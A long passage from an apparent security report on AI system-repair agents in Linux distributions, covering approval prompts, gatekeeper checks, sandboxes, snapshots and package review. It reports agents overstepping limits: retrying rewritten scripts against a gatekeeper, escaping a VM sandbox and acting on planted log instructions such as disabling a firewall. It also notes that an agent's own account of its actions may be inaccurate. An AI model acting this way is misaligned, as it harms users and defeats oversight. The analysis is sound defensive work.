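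### How often people approve

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which shows that they object to some kinds of request.

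Anthropic commissioned a study of how 1,053 paid testers responded to a dangerous request. Each worked on a coding task, and at some point the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

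*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher refusal rate. Eighty volunteers each reviewed 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one example, a user had told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then asked to send the auditor a file, which sounded fine, but it had built the file from the full invoices. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt with a short description approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests.

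The difference between the studies is unsurprising, since Hossain and colleagues' volunteers had nothing to do except review requests, half of which were bad. Anthropic's testers were busy with other work and saw one dangerous prompt among many routine ones. Anthropic's test is closer to ordinary use, though people might be more careful with their own computers than in a test environment. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was replacing these prompts with an automated check.

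Better prompts can help. Hossain and colleagues gave other groups more information, with these results:

| What the volunteers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Description and exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
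| The same information, organised around the action's consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from organising it around consequences could be due to chance, since the uncertainty range included zero. Even with the best prompt, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long.

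Red Hat's approval window shows a description and makes viewing the exact command optional. On this evidence, a distribution should show the command without an extra click, alongside the user's original request. It should also state the effect in plain words, such as "This will delete all stopped containers and the data inside them".

More information won't help much if people have stopped reading approval requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, in which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust. An agent that learns from past approvals could therefore treat approvals given out of fatigue as evidence of trust.

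RHEL Lightspeed advises against confirming every script because the team thinks users should save their attention for riskier requests. The server has a setting that requires these confirmations, but it is off by default. In Smith's demonstration, the setting would have produced about six prompts instead of one, five of them for harmless checks. By the time the important prompt appeared, the user might have been clicking "Allow" automatically.

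I expect this advice is right for most people, but it leaves the gatekeeper as the only check against harmful scripts labelled as read-only. Someone who doesn't trust the gatekeeper to catch them would do better to stay with the fixed tools than to approve dozens of scripts by hand.

### Why two checks may be little better than one

Multiplying the error rates of the gatekeeper and the user can be misleading. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the gatekeeper misses 10% of harmful commands and the user misses 50%. Suppose also that every harmful command reaches both checks, the model gets one attempt, and the sandbox stops nothing.

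The gatekeeper would let through 100 of 1,000 harmful commands. If its errors are independent of the user's, the user would approve half of those, so 50 commands, or 5% of the original total, would run.

But the commands that get past a gatekeeper are probably harder than average for a person to recognise too. If the user approves 90 of the 100, 90 harmful commands run, or 9% of the total. This can happen even if neither check has become worse on average and the user still misses only 50% of all 1,000 commands, because the two checks miss many of the same commands.

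Anthropic's study allows the same calculation with real data. Its automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and missed 116. The testers blocked only six of those 116, so 110 commands, or 10.4% of the total, would have passed both checks. If the errors had been independent, about 9.5% would have passed. Adding the human check would have helped little, more because the testers rarely blocked anything than because their errors overlapped with those of the automated check.

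These figures are for Anthropic's check, and Red Hat's gatekeeper could do better or worse. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that Anthropic's approach is better than constant prompts, but points out that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection than about accidents. In a separate Anthropic test, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models using the automated check. However, the attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, and an attacker who adapted to the current system might do better.

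A misled model is also more likely to get a script past the gatekeeper if it can keep trying. If each rewritten script has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five gets through is about 41%. Real attempts wouldn't be fully independent, but the gatekeeper's explanations could help the model find a version that passes. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described an agent that kept trying other approaches after several refusals. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. RHEL Lightspeed's documented settings include no such limit, and a distribution should ask for one.

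### Defaults for common actions

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites Michael and Roesner, who reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents and found that users often must choose between approving actions repeatedly and relying on an automated review they can't inspect. A distribution can spare users some of these choices by deciding in advance how to treat common actions.

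Setting what an agent may do without asking is easier when each action has its own tool. If an agent can restart a service only through a "restart service" tool, the operating system can recognise the request without using a language model to work out what a script does. linux-mcp-server has fixed tools for reading and scripts that can do almost anything, with nothing in between. A few fixed tools for common repairs would be a useful addition for a desktop distribution. They could use polkit to ask for approval, as systemd-mcp does when it restarts a service.

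The Agentic AI Foundation's *From supervised shells to purpose-built MCP tools* describes a similar change on a small scale. The developer Pavan Madduri had supervised an agent with access to a general command line, but found that access "much broader than the job". For a later project, Madduri used a server with a small set of tools for reading data from graphics cards. Madduri cautions that narrow tools are only one layer of protection, because the server still needs an account with limited access.

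Some actions should be unavailable to the agent even if the user would approve them. Anthropic designed its automated check never to approve sending code or secrets to outside destinations, so users who want to do this have to leave the mode that uses the check or run the command themselves. The extra effort gives them a chance to reconsider, and a planted instruction can't succeed just by getting the user to approve one more prompt.

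A distribution also needs to keep its defaults in place when the upstream developer changes theirs. In August 2026, Anthropic began using its automated check instead of permission prompts by default in new Claude Code sessions on most plans. Administrators can fix the permission mode in advance, and a distribution that packages an agent should do the same if it wants users to keep seeing prompts.

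The defaults below are for a home computer whose owner may not be an expert. An experienced administrator could reasonably loosen some of them. Each approval should cover only one action, so polkit should not be set to allow similar requests for a short period without asking again.

| Action | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read logs | Allow with a local model. With a hosted model, ask at the start of each session and show which logs the provider will receive. | Reading changes nothing, but logs can contain private data and planted instructions. |
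| Restart a service | Ask each time and name the service. | A restart is usually easy to recover from, but it can interrupt work or cut off a remote connection. |
| Install a package | Ask each time, list everything that will be installed, and allow only the distribution's own archive. | Installation scripts can run as root, and removing the package may not undo their changes. |
| Edit boot settings | Don't let the agent make the change. It can explain the steps for the user to carry out. | A mistake can stop the machine from starting, and the agent can't repair a machine that won't start. |
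| Add a repository | Refuse. The user can add one outside the agent. | Whoever controls the repository can send software to the machine in later updates. |

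## Confining the agent with a sandbox

A default such as "never add a repository" protects a machine only if something enforces it. Red Hat's server relies on a language model to do this, whereas a sandbox relies on the operating system, which blocks a forbidden action even if the model, the gatekeeper and the user all approved it.

### What each layer enforces

Ubuntu and several other distributions use AppArmor, a security module in the kernel. Each program it confines has a profile listing the files, network access and other permissions the program may use. Oliver Calder, an engineer at Canonical, explains in *Permissions Prompting* that AppArmor blocks any operation the profile does not allow.

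A snap's packager lists the "interfaces" the program needs, such as "camera" or "home", and snapd, the service that installs and runs snaps, generates the profile from that list. Snapd also filters the requests the program can make to the kernel and limits which devices it can open. According to Ubuntu's *Snap confinement*, the home interface connects automatically and excludes hidden files and folders. A few interfaces, including one that lets a snap install and remove other snaps, are so powerful that the Snap Store's reviewers must approve each use.

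All of this applies only to "strict" snaps. "Classic" snaps are unconfined and have much the same access to the machine as a traditional package. Even a strict snap may be less confined than its packager intended, because older kernels don't support every AppArmor rule.

A smaller tool, bubblewrap, starts a program with its own view of the file system. Whoever launches the program chooses which folders it can see and which of those it can change. Its developers' README, quoted in *bubblewrap* (2023), warns that the level of protection is "entirely determined by the arguments passed to bubblewrap". A coding agent's vendor usually supplies those arguments.

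Landlock, another kernel feature, lets a program give up access to files it doesn't need, so the program's own developers normally write the rules. Landlock's *Integrations* lists Debian, Fedora, Arch, Ubuntu and openSUSE among the distributions that enable it by default, and Codex among the programs that use it.

An administrator can also use systemd-run to start a single command as a temporary service with limits that make system folders read-only, stop the command from gaining new privileges, or cap its memory. The administrator sets these limits each time, and some fail silently. Mark Bartlett tested several ways of cutting an agent off from the internet for InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out* (2026) and found that services running under the user's account let all traffic through even when they were set to block the network. A distribution that ships such a setting should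 also ship a test that tries to connect from inside the sandbox and passes only if the connection fails.

Containers and virtual machines give the agent a separate system to work in, and the user decides which folders to share with it. A container uses the host's kernel, while a virtual machine runs its own and is therefore harder to escape from.

Even the stronger layers have had exploitable flaws. *Ubuntu snap-confine Vulnerability Enables Local Root Access* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported a flaw in Ubuntu's snap sandboxing that let local users become root on default installations. SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* reported that an AI agent escaped a virtual machine through a previously unknown flaw in Linux. A distribution that relies on a sandbox has to patch it quickly and should keep its other checks.

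### A file request on Ubuntu

Suppose Ubuntu shipped an agent as a strictly confined snap with the home interface, which gives it access to most of the user's files. A user asks it about the Wi-Fi, and it tries to read Documents/router.txt, where the user has noted the router's settings. Normally it would succeed without the user noticing. With permissions prompting, a newer Ubuntu feature, the user would first get a prompt to allow or deny the access.

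When the agent asks the kernel to open the file, AppArmor intercepts the request. The agent's profile has a rule that allows it, but snapd has marked that rule "prompt", so AppArmor holds the request and passes it to snapd. If the user has already given an answer that covers this program and this file, snapd replies without prompting the user again.

Otherwise, snapd notifies a small desktop program, which opens a window describing the request. The user decides whether to allow it, which permissions and files the answer covers, and whether the answer applies once, until logout, or forever. The desktop program sends the answer to snapd, which stores it as a rule for future requests unless it applies only once. Snapd then replies to AppArmor, which allows or blocks access to the file.

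If the agent tried to read the user's SSH key, AppArmor would block the attempt without prompting the user, because the key is in a hidden folder. Calder describes prompting as "a filter, rather than a hole punch", because it can withhold access that an interface grants but can't grant any more. The general file-reading tool in linux-mcp-server has no such limit on access.

Saved permission choices suit a photo editor better than an agent, because a photo editor opens pictures for much the same reason every time, while an agent's reason for opening files can change with each prompt. If the user chose "always allow" for the Documents folder during the Wi-Fi repair, the agent would still have access next month, when a planted instruction sends it looking for tax returns. An agent's permissions should probably expire when the user logs out, at the latest.

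Asking about every file would soon cause approval fatigue. It would be better to write the rules in advance, as Calder suggests for programs that run unattended on servers. In his example, a video converter may use only the Videos folder, so it never needs to ask. A distribution could ship an agent with similar rules.

The stored rules also need protection. According to Debian's changelog for snapd, changing or deleting a rule no longer requires authentication through polkit. This is convenient for the user, but an unconfined agent running under the same account may also be able to change the rules.

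Prompting is still experimental in Ubuntu 26.04, and users have to turn it on. It covers files in the home folder, the camera and the microphone, so it doesn't control whether an agent can restart a service. It also doesn't cover classic snaps or traditional packages, the source of many of the editors and programming tools that Ubuntu users install.

### The vendor's sandbox or the distribution's

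Many coding agents come with their own sandbox. Canonical's guide for developers, *Developing with AI on Ubuntu*, welcomes this but lists several weaknesses. The agent supplies the rules that are supposed to restrict it. A serious flaw in the shared kernel could let the agent escape. The agent also often inherits the session's environment variables, settings passed from program to program that sometimes include access tokens. Each sandbox protects against only one agent, so Claude Code's sandbox doesn't protect someone who uses Cursor.

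The guide recommends running agents in LXD or Multipass, Canonical's tools for containers and virtual machines. Its author shares only the project folder with the container, runs the agent inside, and edits the same files from outside with a normal editor. Canonical has an interest in promoting its tools, but the same setup works with other companies' containers.

A vendor does have the big advantage of knowing how its agent works. Nysasounds, a volunteer who tried to package Codex as a strict snap, reports in *Classic confinement request for: codex* that Codex asks whether the user trusts a folder before it starts work there, and asks again before it reaches outside that folder. Nysasounds also found that the snap's sandbox can interfere with the one Codex builds for itself.

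A distribution's sandbox is independent of the agent, so a bad update to the agent doesn't change the sandbox's rules. The distribution can also sandbox add-ons, including the MCP servers that Codex's own sandbox leaves out. But volunteers have to write the rules and keep them working with programs that change every few days.

Some developers have separated the sandbox from the agent without waiting for distributions to do it. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototypes that run each command from Claude Code, Codex or Pi in a Linux sandbox, where the command can reach only the folders and internet hosts the user has allowed. The setup instructions for Apache Magpie fix the version of bubblewrap, the sandboxing tool, but always install the latest Claude Code. This is sensible because the agent gets its security fixes and the sandbox doesn't change unexpectedly.

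Shadowfetch, a small distribution based on Debian's testing branch, puts the same boundary around several agents. Linuxiac's *Shadowfetch Linux 3.0 Launches Fireline for Safer AI Coding Agents* describes a launcher that starts Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or a similar tool inside bubblewrap. In this sandbox, the operating system is read-only, and the agent can write only to the chosen project in the user's Workspaces folder. The launcher removes environment variables that contain keys or tokens, and the user can turn off network access. If the launcher works as described, it deals with every weakness in Canonical's list except the shared kernel. It is also simple enough for a larger community to copy.

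### The OpenShell snap

In June 2026, Canonical and NVIDIA announced a snap of OpenShell, NVIDIA's open source program for running each agent in its own sandbox. Canonical's *Securing AI agent workflows on Ubuntu with the new NVIDIA OpenShell snap* (2026) says "every permission is verified by the runtime before execution". This is a marketing claim, and NVIDIA's documentation is worded more carefully.

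Some of OpenShell's defaults are strong. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, OpenShell blocks every internet connection that its policy doesn't list, makes system folders read-only and prevents the agent from running as root. It also keeps the model provider's key outside the sandbox so the agent can't leak it.

Other defaults are weaker. If the kernel doesn't support Landlock, or OpenShell can't open a folder named in the policy, the sandbox starts without those restrictions and logs a serious warning. OpenShell can inspect individual web requests, but by default it only records violations without blocking them. If the policy doesn't require inspection, OpenShell checks the destination and the program making the connection, then passes along whatever the agent sends.

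NVIDIA recommends starting in this logging mode, studying the results, and then switching to enforcement. That suits a company with administrators, and Canonical's announcement is aimed at companies, but a home user won't study the logs. To offer OpenShell to beginners, a distribution would need to write and test a policy itself, turn on enforcement, and prevent the sandbox from starting when Landlock doesn't work.

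### Which failures a sandbox limits

An agent can do damage through a mistake, a planted instruction or a compromised component. A sandbox limits the damage from all three by putting most of the machine out of reach. Drop's developer gives an example of each for this small sandboxing tool. A mistaken command to delete the home folder doesn't touch the real one, an agent following a planted instruction to look for SSH keys finds nothing, and a malicious package can damage only what is inside the sandbox.

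The damage a compromised component can do depends largely on where it runs. A malicious skill inside the sandbox faces the same limits as the agent that loads it. But if the agent supplies its own sandbox, a malicious update to the agent can remove it. Traditional packages can also run installation scripts as root, before any sandbox around the agent exists.

A sandbox can't prevent an agent from misusing the access it has been granted. kumestra's guide to bubblewrap gives the example of a program that needs to write to a project folder. If a bug makes the program delete everything in that folder, bubblewrap can't stop it, because its rules distinguish reading from writing but not good changes from bad ones. Similarly, NVIDIA warns that the agent could send files, credentials or past conversations to any destination the network policy allows.

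A sandbox can't stop an agent from misusing the permissions it has, which matters most when the agent repairs the system. Suppose a distribution lets its agent change firewall settings, because some network faults can't be fixed otherwise. If an attacker plants a log line that tricks the agent into turning the firewall off, the agent is still acting within its sandbox, so only the gatekeeper or the user could catch the change.

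### Coding agents packaged without confinement

Distributions often don't sandbox the popular coding agents their users install. Even Arch, which is on ZDNet's AI-free list, carries at least two coding agents in its official Extra repository. One is Qwen Code, as Arch Linux's *qwen-code 0.15.3-1* (2026) shows. Another is Codex, and Arch Linux's *openai-codex 0.173.0-1* (2026) lists bubblewrap as a required dependency of the 2 December build. Arch therefore supplies the sandboxing tool, but Codex sets the rules. Claude Code is available through the Arch User Repository (AUR), a collection of unofficial, user-submitted build scripts, according to AUR's *Package Details*. All three are ordinary packages, so they can access whatever the user can unless they restrict themselves.

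Some agents in the Snap Store are confined more strictly. Snap Store's *Claude Code* (2026) describes a strict snap made by a community member, not by Anthropic, that can open users' files only after they follow extra instructions. According to the Snap Store, the same packager's snap of GitHub's Copilot CLI works the same way.

OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant, has no confinement. In *Classic confinement request for openclaw*, kenvandine explained that he had tried running it as a strict snap, but it kept getting blocked from new files and programs. No combination of interfaces allows a strict snap to open any path and run any binary. The reviewers approved a classic snap. Its documentation recommends running it inside an LXD container, but users can ignore that advice. Kenvandine has made the same argument for two smaller agents in *Classic confinement request for picoclaw* and *Classic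 confinement request for zeroclaw*.

Other packagers had less success. The reviewers turned down nysasounds's request for Codex because he belonged neither to the upstream project nor to a trusted packaging group. They also refused Terminal Agent, a tool for monitoring and troubleshooting a machine. In *Classic confinment*, its developer, beza, pointed out that coding agents are meant to work in one directory, whereas Terminal Agent helps with the whole operating system. A reviewer accepted the technical case but said that classic snaps are for mature, well-known software from well-known publishers.

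That policy usefully keeps unknown publishers from getting unrestricted access to people's machines, but it does nothing about mistakes or planted instructions in approved agents. A refusal also doesn't necessarily make users safer. Nysasounds wanted to package Codex because the alternative was to install it from npm, where the Snap Store's rules don't apply.

### Repairing the system from inside a sandbox

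Beza's distinction explains why a system agent is so hard to confine. A coding agent can do most of its job inside a project folder, but a repair agent has to change the system, which a sandbox is meant to prevent. *Sandboxing and AI* (akingscote, 2026) calls it a paradox that people restrict their agents while letting them perform many privileged actions.

The small desktop assistant linux-ai can be installed as a strict snap, which limits its tools for running commands and editing files to the home folder and the connected interfaces. For "unrestricted access to your machine", its *Snap package* documentation tells users to install a traditional package instead. A user with a broken system would probably do so, and the agent would then make its riskiest changes without a sandbox.

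OpenShell's defaults would cause the same problem. They would block even the one-word correction to a web server's configuration in Red Hat's training exercise. The configuration is normally in /etc, which OpenShell makes read-only, and restarting the server needs privileges that OpenShell doesn't grant.

Diagnosis is much easier to confine, because reading logs and checking services changes nothing. The reviewer who refused Terminal Agent suggested the "system-observe" interface, which lets a strictly confined snap see process information. A distribution can therefore keep the agent in a tight sandbox while it investigates, and handle repairs another way.

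One option is to keep the agent in the sandbox and have it ask a separate privileged helper to perform any of a short list of actions, roughly as in systemd-mcp's current design. According to pkg.go.dev, systemd-mcp has separate read and write permissions when an administrator runs it over a network, so an agent could get read access without write access. The distribution can also confine the helper, much as AppArmor limits what services in strict snaps can do even though they often run as root.

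Like any fixed tool, a helper can do only what its developers anticipated, which probably wouldn't include raising the inode limit, as in Smith's demonstration. Each new action also gives a misled agent something else to misuse, so a distribution could keep the list of actions short and have the agent explain other repairs to the user.

The agent could also work on a disposable copy of the system in a container or virtual machine. It could try several fixes there, and the user would apply the successful one to the real machine. This should work well for the misspelled configuration file. It wouldn't help with the faulty Wi-Fi driver, because a virtual machine doesn't normally have the laptop's wireless card and a container uses the host's drivers. A full copy also contains the user's secrets unless someone removes them, so the agent would still need limits on its network access. Before the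 user applies a fix, someone has to check that it does nothing else, which is hard for a beginner.

### Snapshots and what rollback cannot undo

The remaining option is to let the agent change the real system but make its changes easy to reverse. Btrfs, a file system available on most distributions, can take a snapshot almost instantly because it doesn't copy the files. Instead, it keeps the old data when files change, so a snapshot takes up more space only as those changes accumulate.

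Shadowfetch uses this approach for both projects and the operating system. Before each agent session, it saves a checkpoint of the project folder and writes an entry in the system log. On Btrfs the checkpoint can be a snapshot, and on other file systems it is an ordinary archive. After the session, the user can see what changed and restore the earlier version. For the operating system, Shadowfetch offers restore points on Btrfs installations and an updater that simulates package changes before making them.

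It also gives agents an MCP server for "creating and managing" checkpoints, in Linuxiac's words. An agent should be able to create checkpoints but not delete them, or one bad command could destroy both the work and the backup. An agent with unrestricted root access can also delete system snapshots, so rollback works best alongside a helper or sandbox that keeps the snapshots out of reach.

Restoring a snapshot reverses only changes to the files it covers. If the agent has sent an SSH key to a stranger, the user has to replace that key on every machine that accepts it. Restoring the snapshot also can't unsend emails or recover deleted cloud storage. Firmware is stored outside the disk, so a bad firmware update remains after the rollback.

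Rollback can cause losses of its own. If a user restores Monday's snapshot on Thursday, they lose everything saved in the restored folders since Monday, along with any security updates installed in that time. Distributions can avoid some of this by leaving home folders out of system snapshots, but then a snapshot can't recover photos the agent deleted from those folders.

The user also has to notice that something is wrong. It's obvious when a machine won't start, and a boot menu that offers the last working snapshot would then be a great help. But if an agent fixes the Wi-Fi by turning off the firewall, the machine seems to work better than before, and the user may not discover the change until the snapshots from before it have expired. A distribution that takes a snapshot first can reasonably let an agent edit ordinary configuration files more freely, but it shouldn't relax the rules on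 network access or security settings just because it has a snapshot.

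## Reviewing a privileged agent before it enters the archive

The sandbox profile, privileged helper and polkit rules that limit an agent all come in packages. A mistake in any of them can undo the protection, and the best time to catch it is when the package is first submitted to the archive. Debian, Fedora and openSUSE all review new packages, but of the three only openSUSE routinely sends privileged components to security specialists.

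### What Debian and Fedora check

Debian holds each new package in a queue called NEW until a reviewer accepts it. A separate team has run the queue since the start of 2026, and Debian's *DFSG NEW Queue* describes its members as "enablers, not gatekeepers". They check that each package is legal for Debian to distribute, follows Debian's packaging rules, and meets the Debian Free Software Guidelines (DFSG), the project's definition of free software. They promise to cite the exact rule when they reject a package, and they publish their notes on the dashboard that LWN's *Debian DFSG Team announces new dashboard and queue processes* (2026) reported.

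According to Debian's *NEW checklist*, reviewers look for programs without matching source code, inaccurate copyright files and faulty maintainer scripts, which run as root when a user installs or removes the package. They also consider the quality of the code. But Debian's *The DFSG, Licensing & New Packages Team* makes the maintainer responsible for ensuring that the package has no serious bugs, and the reviewers' list of reasons for rejection states that "we don't test packages". An agent with a clear licence but flawed polkit checks could therefore get through. Ubuntu's reviewers have similar priorities. According to Ubuntu's *NEW review*, their three jobs are to manage package names, check licences and put each package in the right part of the archive.

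Fedora's *Package Review Guidelines* require the reviewer to confirm that the package builds, that its licence is acceptable and that its source code matches upstream's. Reviewers check the source code by comparing checksums, short fingerprints that change if a file changes. A match shows that the packager didn't alter the code, but the reviewer still has to trust upstream. Fedora recommends but doesn't require running the program to see if it works. In a 2015 discussion of whether reviewers perform the checks they tick off, a developer wrote that Fedora's process guards "only against mistakes or ignorance", not deception.

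Fedora's *Privilege escalation policy* also bars ordinary users from changing how the whole system behaves without an administrator's authentication. In Fedora's *Generalize policy about privilege escalation and Administrator user accounts*, the engineering committee FESCo recorded that it decides on anything that needs more privilege. A comment on the same ticket mentioned an existing exception, in which GNOME's settings program broke the policy to let administrators change the time or the computer's name without typing a password. That is reasonable when a person clicks the button, but an agent running in an administrator's session might be able to make the same changes without a prompt.

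### openSUSE's extra security review

openSUSE enforces its security review through the build system. openSUSE's *Package security guidelines* list the features that need approval from the security team at SUSE, the company that sponsors the project. They include new D-Bus services, polkit actions, sudo configuration files and background services that start by default. When a package contains one of these without approval, a checking tool reports an error with a "badness" of 10,000, and the package can't build for the main repository. The packager then files a request, and a security engineer reads the code and either declines it or adds the component to a list of approved ones. This mostly takes a week or two. In openSUSE's *AUDIT-0*, for example, the check stopped a D-Bus service for installing software until someone had reviewed it.

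For some files, the approval covers the exact contents. If the packager or upstream changes a setting in an approved D-Bus configuration file, the checksum no longer matches and the file goes back for review. Changes to comments or spacing don't trigger another review.

These checksums cover only the configuration files, not the program itself. The service rtkit, which gives ordinary programs priority on the processor, went more than a decade without a review. The SUSE Security Team (2026) reviewed it again because an update had changed its D-Bus configuration. An agent's helper could likewise gain new behaviour without a new review, as long as its configuration stayed the same.

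Some agents wouldn't trigger the review. An agent might install none of the listed files if it runs as the logged-in user and calls sudo, or if it requests root through pkexec's standard action. Services inside snaps also go unreviewed. When openSUSE's snap packagers wanted these services to work like any others, the security team agreed but asked for a notice telling users that its reviews don't cover them.

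An agent can also make existing services riskier. The team considered bootkitd, a D-Bus service for changing boot settings, a simple case because only root can call it. That reasoning is sound for bootkitd alone, but an agent running as root can also call it, and so can anyone who gets a planted instruction past the model. The agent's reviewer therefore has to consider what is already installed as well as what the package adds.

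### How deepin's desktop got around the review

deepin, the distribution with AI built into its search and mail programs, has its own desktop, which openSUSE also carried until May 2025. AI played no part in the dispute that led to its removal. It was about privileged D-Bus services, which a system agent would also depend on. The fullest account is SUSE Security Team's *Removal of Deepin Desktop from openSUSE due to Packaging Policy Violation* (2025).

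The first review request, in December 2017, was for deepin-api, a service that ran as root. The security team was reorganising and took about six months to start the review. The reviewers then found that any user could run certain commands as root with arguments of their choice. In some places, the code had only a "TODO" where the permission check belonged. The developers' first fixes were incomplete, the discussion stalled, and SUSE didn't approve the service until August 2021.

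The file manager, submitted in 2019, was worse. In *AUDIT-STALE*, the bug report for that review, Gerstner called its background service "a security nightmare". It let any user add anyone to any group, change other people's passwords for shared folders, or destroy almost any file by formatting it as if it were a disk. New versions arrived in October 2022, November 2023 and April 2024. Each fixed some flaws but left others or added new ones, and SUSE never approved the service.

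On 27 April 2021, the volunteer who packaged deepin for openSUSE added a package called deepin-feature-enable. During installation, it showed a "license agreement" saying that the SUSE security team had doubts about deepin's security, but that the desktop needed certain components to work properly. If the user typed "y", the package unpacked the missing D-Bus and polkit files from compressed archives into the system folders. The build check looks at the files a package installs in the normal way, so it didn't catch these files.

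The security team found the package in January 2025, more than three and a half years later. By then it had shipped with releases in 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the release history in SUSE's *deepin-feature-enable*. The packager had never submitted some of deepin's core services for review, though the team had assumed that most of the services had passed by that time. It discovered this only because it was reviewing another deepin component, which had a flaw that let local users become root. During that review the team installed the whole desktop for the first time in years, and the "license agreement" appeared on the reviewer's screen.

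On 7 May 2025, SUSE announced the removal of the desktop from Tumbleweed, the continuously updated version of openSUSE, and from the upcoming Leap 16.0. In the older Leap 15.6, the team removed only deepin-feature-enable. Uninstalling that package didn't delete the files it had unpacked, because the package manager had no record of them. The policy violation prompted the removal, but the team also cited years of incomplete fixes and poor communication. It said that deepin's developers lacked a security culture, and that it had found problems nearly every time it examined a component.

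In February 2021, the packager, Hillwood Yang, had told SUSE in *AUDIT-0*, another review request, that deepin's developers said they had neither the time nor the people to deal with security issues. He said he therefore couldn't continue bringing the desktop to openSUSE, but was still trying to maintain the deepin applications already there. He was also open about the idea of a workaround. When S. B. asked in *X11:Deepin*, a bug report requesting the desktop, how to run its "installers", Yang replied that openSUSE didn't allow them but that he would provide "a similar method in a special package".

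SUSE doesn't think Yang acted in bad faith, and the dialog did tell users about the security concerns. But someone who has already decided to install a desktop is unlikely to stop at a warning if half the desktop won't work unless they continue. Volunteers who package agents will also recognize Yang's position. He couldn't fix upstream's code, upstream wasn't fixing it properly, and users kept asking for the software.

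After the announcement, deepin's developers wrote to SUSE and published a plan to improve their security. They intended to fix all remaining reported issues by the end of May 2025. In *openSUSE removes Deepin from official distro on security grounds*, on Arch Linux's mailing list, the Arch packager said the policy violation was specific to openSUSE but the concerns about the software applied to Arch as well.

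The Deepin package maintainer (SUSE doesn't say whether this was still Yang) later reported that upstream had fixed everything, and the SUSE Security Team reviewed two components again. The code of a small screen brightness service was clean, although any user could call the service. The account management service had new flaws. One exposed a user's new password in the command line of a running process, and another could have let a local user become root. The maintainer says fixes for these exist too, but the team, which now gives Deepin low priority, hadn't checked them as of April 2026.

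### A review procedure for an agent

deepin's unapproved files got past an automated check and turned up when someone installed the software and watched what happened. A review of an agent should start the same way, on a spare virtual machine. The reviewer installs the package, says yes to every offer, gives the agent a few ordinary tasks and compares the machine before and after. The six steps below build on that.

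| Step | What the reviewer does | How a failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| List the privileged entry points | Look for new D-Bus services, polkit actions, sudo rules and processes running as root. | A privileged file appears that belongs to no package, or a root process keeps running after the task ends. |
| Test who may call them | Call every function from a second ordinary account, without entering a password. | The call succeeds, or the password window names a different action. |
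| Read the instructions and skills | Read every prompt, skill and script in the package, with a tool that reveals invisible characters. | The text tells the agent to skip a confirmation, or to fetch more instructions from a web address. |
| List the remote services | Record all network connections from the first start onwards. | The agent contacts a host that its documentation doesn't mention, or contacts one before the user has chosen a model. |
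| Find any self-updater | Search the code for downloads, then install an old version and leave it running for several days. | The running program's checksum no longer matches the file in the package. |
| Check the defaults | Create a new account and click through the setup without changing anything. | The agent is on, sends data to a hosted model, or changes the system without asking. |

The second step requires reading the code as well as testing it, because some flaws appear only when an attacker gets the timing right. SUSE repeatedly found one such flaw in deepin. A service that receives a request has to identify the sender to polkit. If it supplies only the caller's process ID, the caller can try to substitute a more privileged process before polkit looks up that ID, so that polkit checks the wrong process and approves the request. A reviewer who calls the function by hand will see a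 correct refusal every time. The flaw is easy to recognise in the code, because the service identifies callers with the polkit type "unix-process" when it should normally use their D-Bus name.

rtkit has a different weakness that reviewers should look for. Its D-Bus configuration lists the functions that ordinary users may not call and allows all the others. Nothing is wrong with the list today, but if a developer adds a function and forgets to update it, every user can call the new function. An agent's helper should list the functions that users may call and refuse everything else.

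Reviewers need to read a skill as carefully as they would a maintainer script, even though it looks like documentation. If a skill includes normal forum advice such as "If the service does not start, disable the security module and try again", an agent with system privileges may carry it out on thousands of machines.

Self-updaters are the easiest to miss, since an updater that checks once a month won't show up in a three-day test. Installing the program in a folder that only root can change helps, but an agent running as the user can still download a newer copy to the home folder and run it. Omarchy's launchers, which download the agent from npm, would fail this step immediately, as would any package that contains only a downloader. The cleanest solution is for the maintainer to remove the updater from the package and check that the agent still works.

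### What source code can't tell a reviewer

A reviewer can read an agent program's code to find out which tools it offers, when it requires approval and where it sends data. But the choice of tool is made by the model, a file containing billions of numbers called weights. The model's response to a log containing a recommendation to turn off the firewall, for example, depends on all the weights together and the text in the prompt, which is why the models in Shah's test reacted so differently to the same planted commands. The reviewer can't find a line in the file that determines the response, and if the model runs on a provider's servers, the reviewer doesn't have the file.

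Behavioural tests can fill part of this gap. The reviewer prepares a virtual machine with a known fault, such as the misspelled setting in Red Hat's web server exercise, asks the agent to fix it, and records every tool call. Some runs should include an instruction planted in the logs, and some should have no fault at all, because a model may make unnecessary changes to a working machine. After each run, the reviewer should check the state of the machine rather than rely on the agent's report of what it did.

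The same model can respond differently to the same request, so one clean run is weak evidence that an agent is safe. If an agent does something harmful in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of seeing *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After 50 clean runs, a reviewer can rule out only failure rates above about 6%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 clean runs for each scenario and each version of the model. The calculation also assumes that users will meet situations like those in the test, but an attacker will look for one that the test left out.

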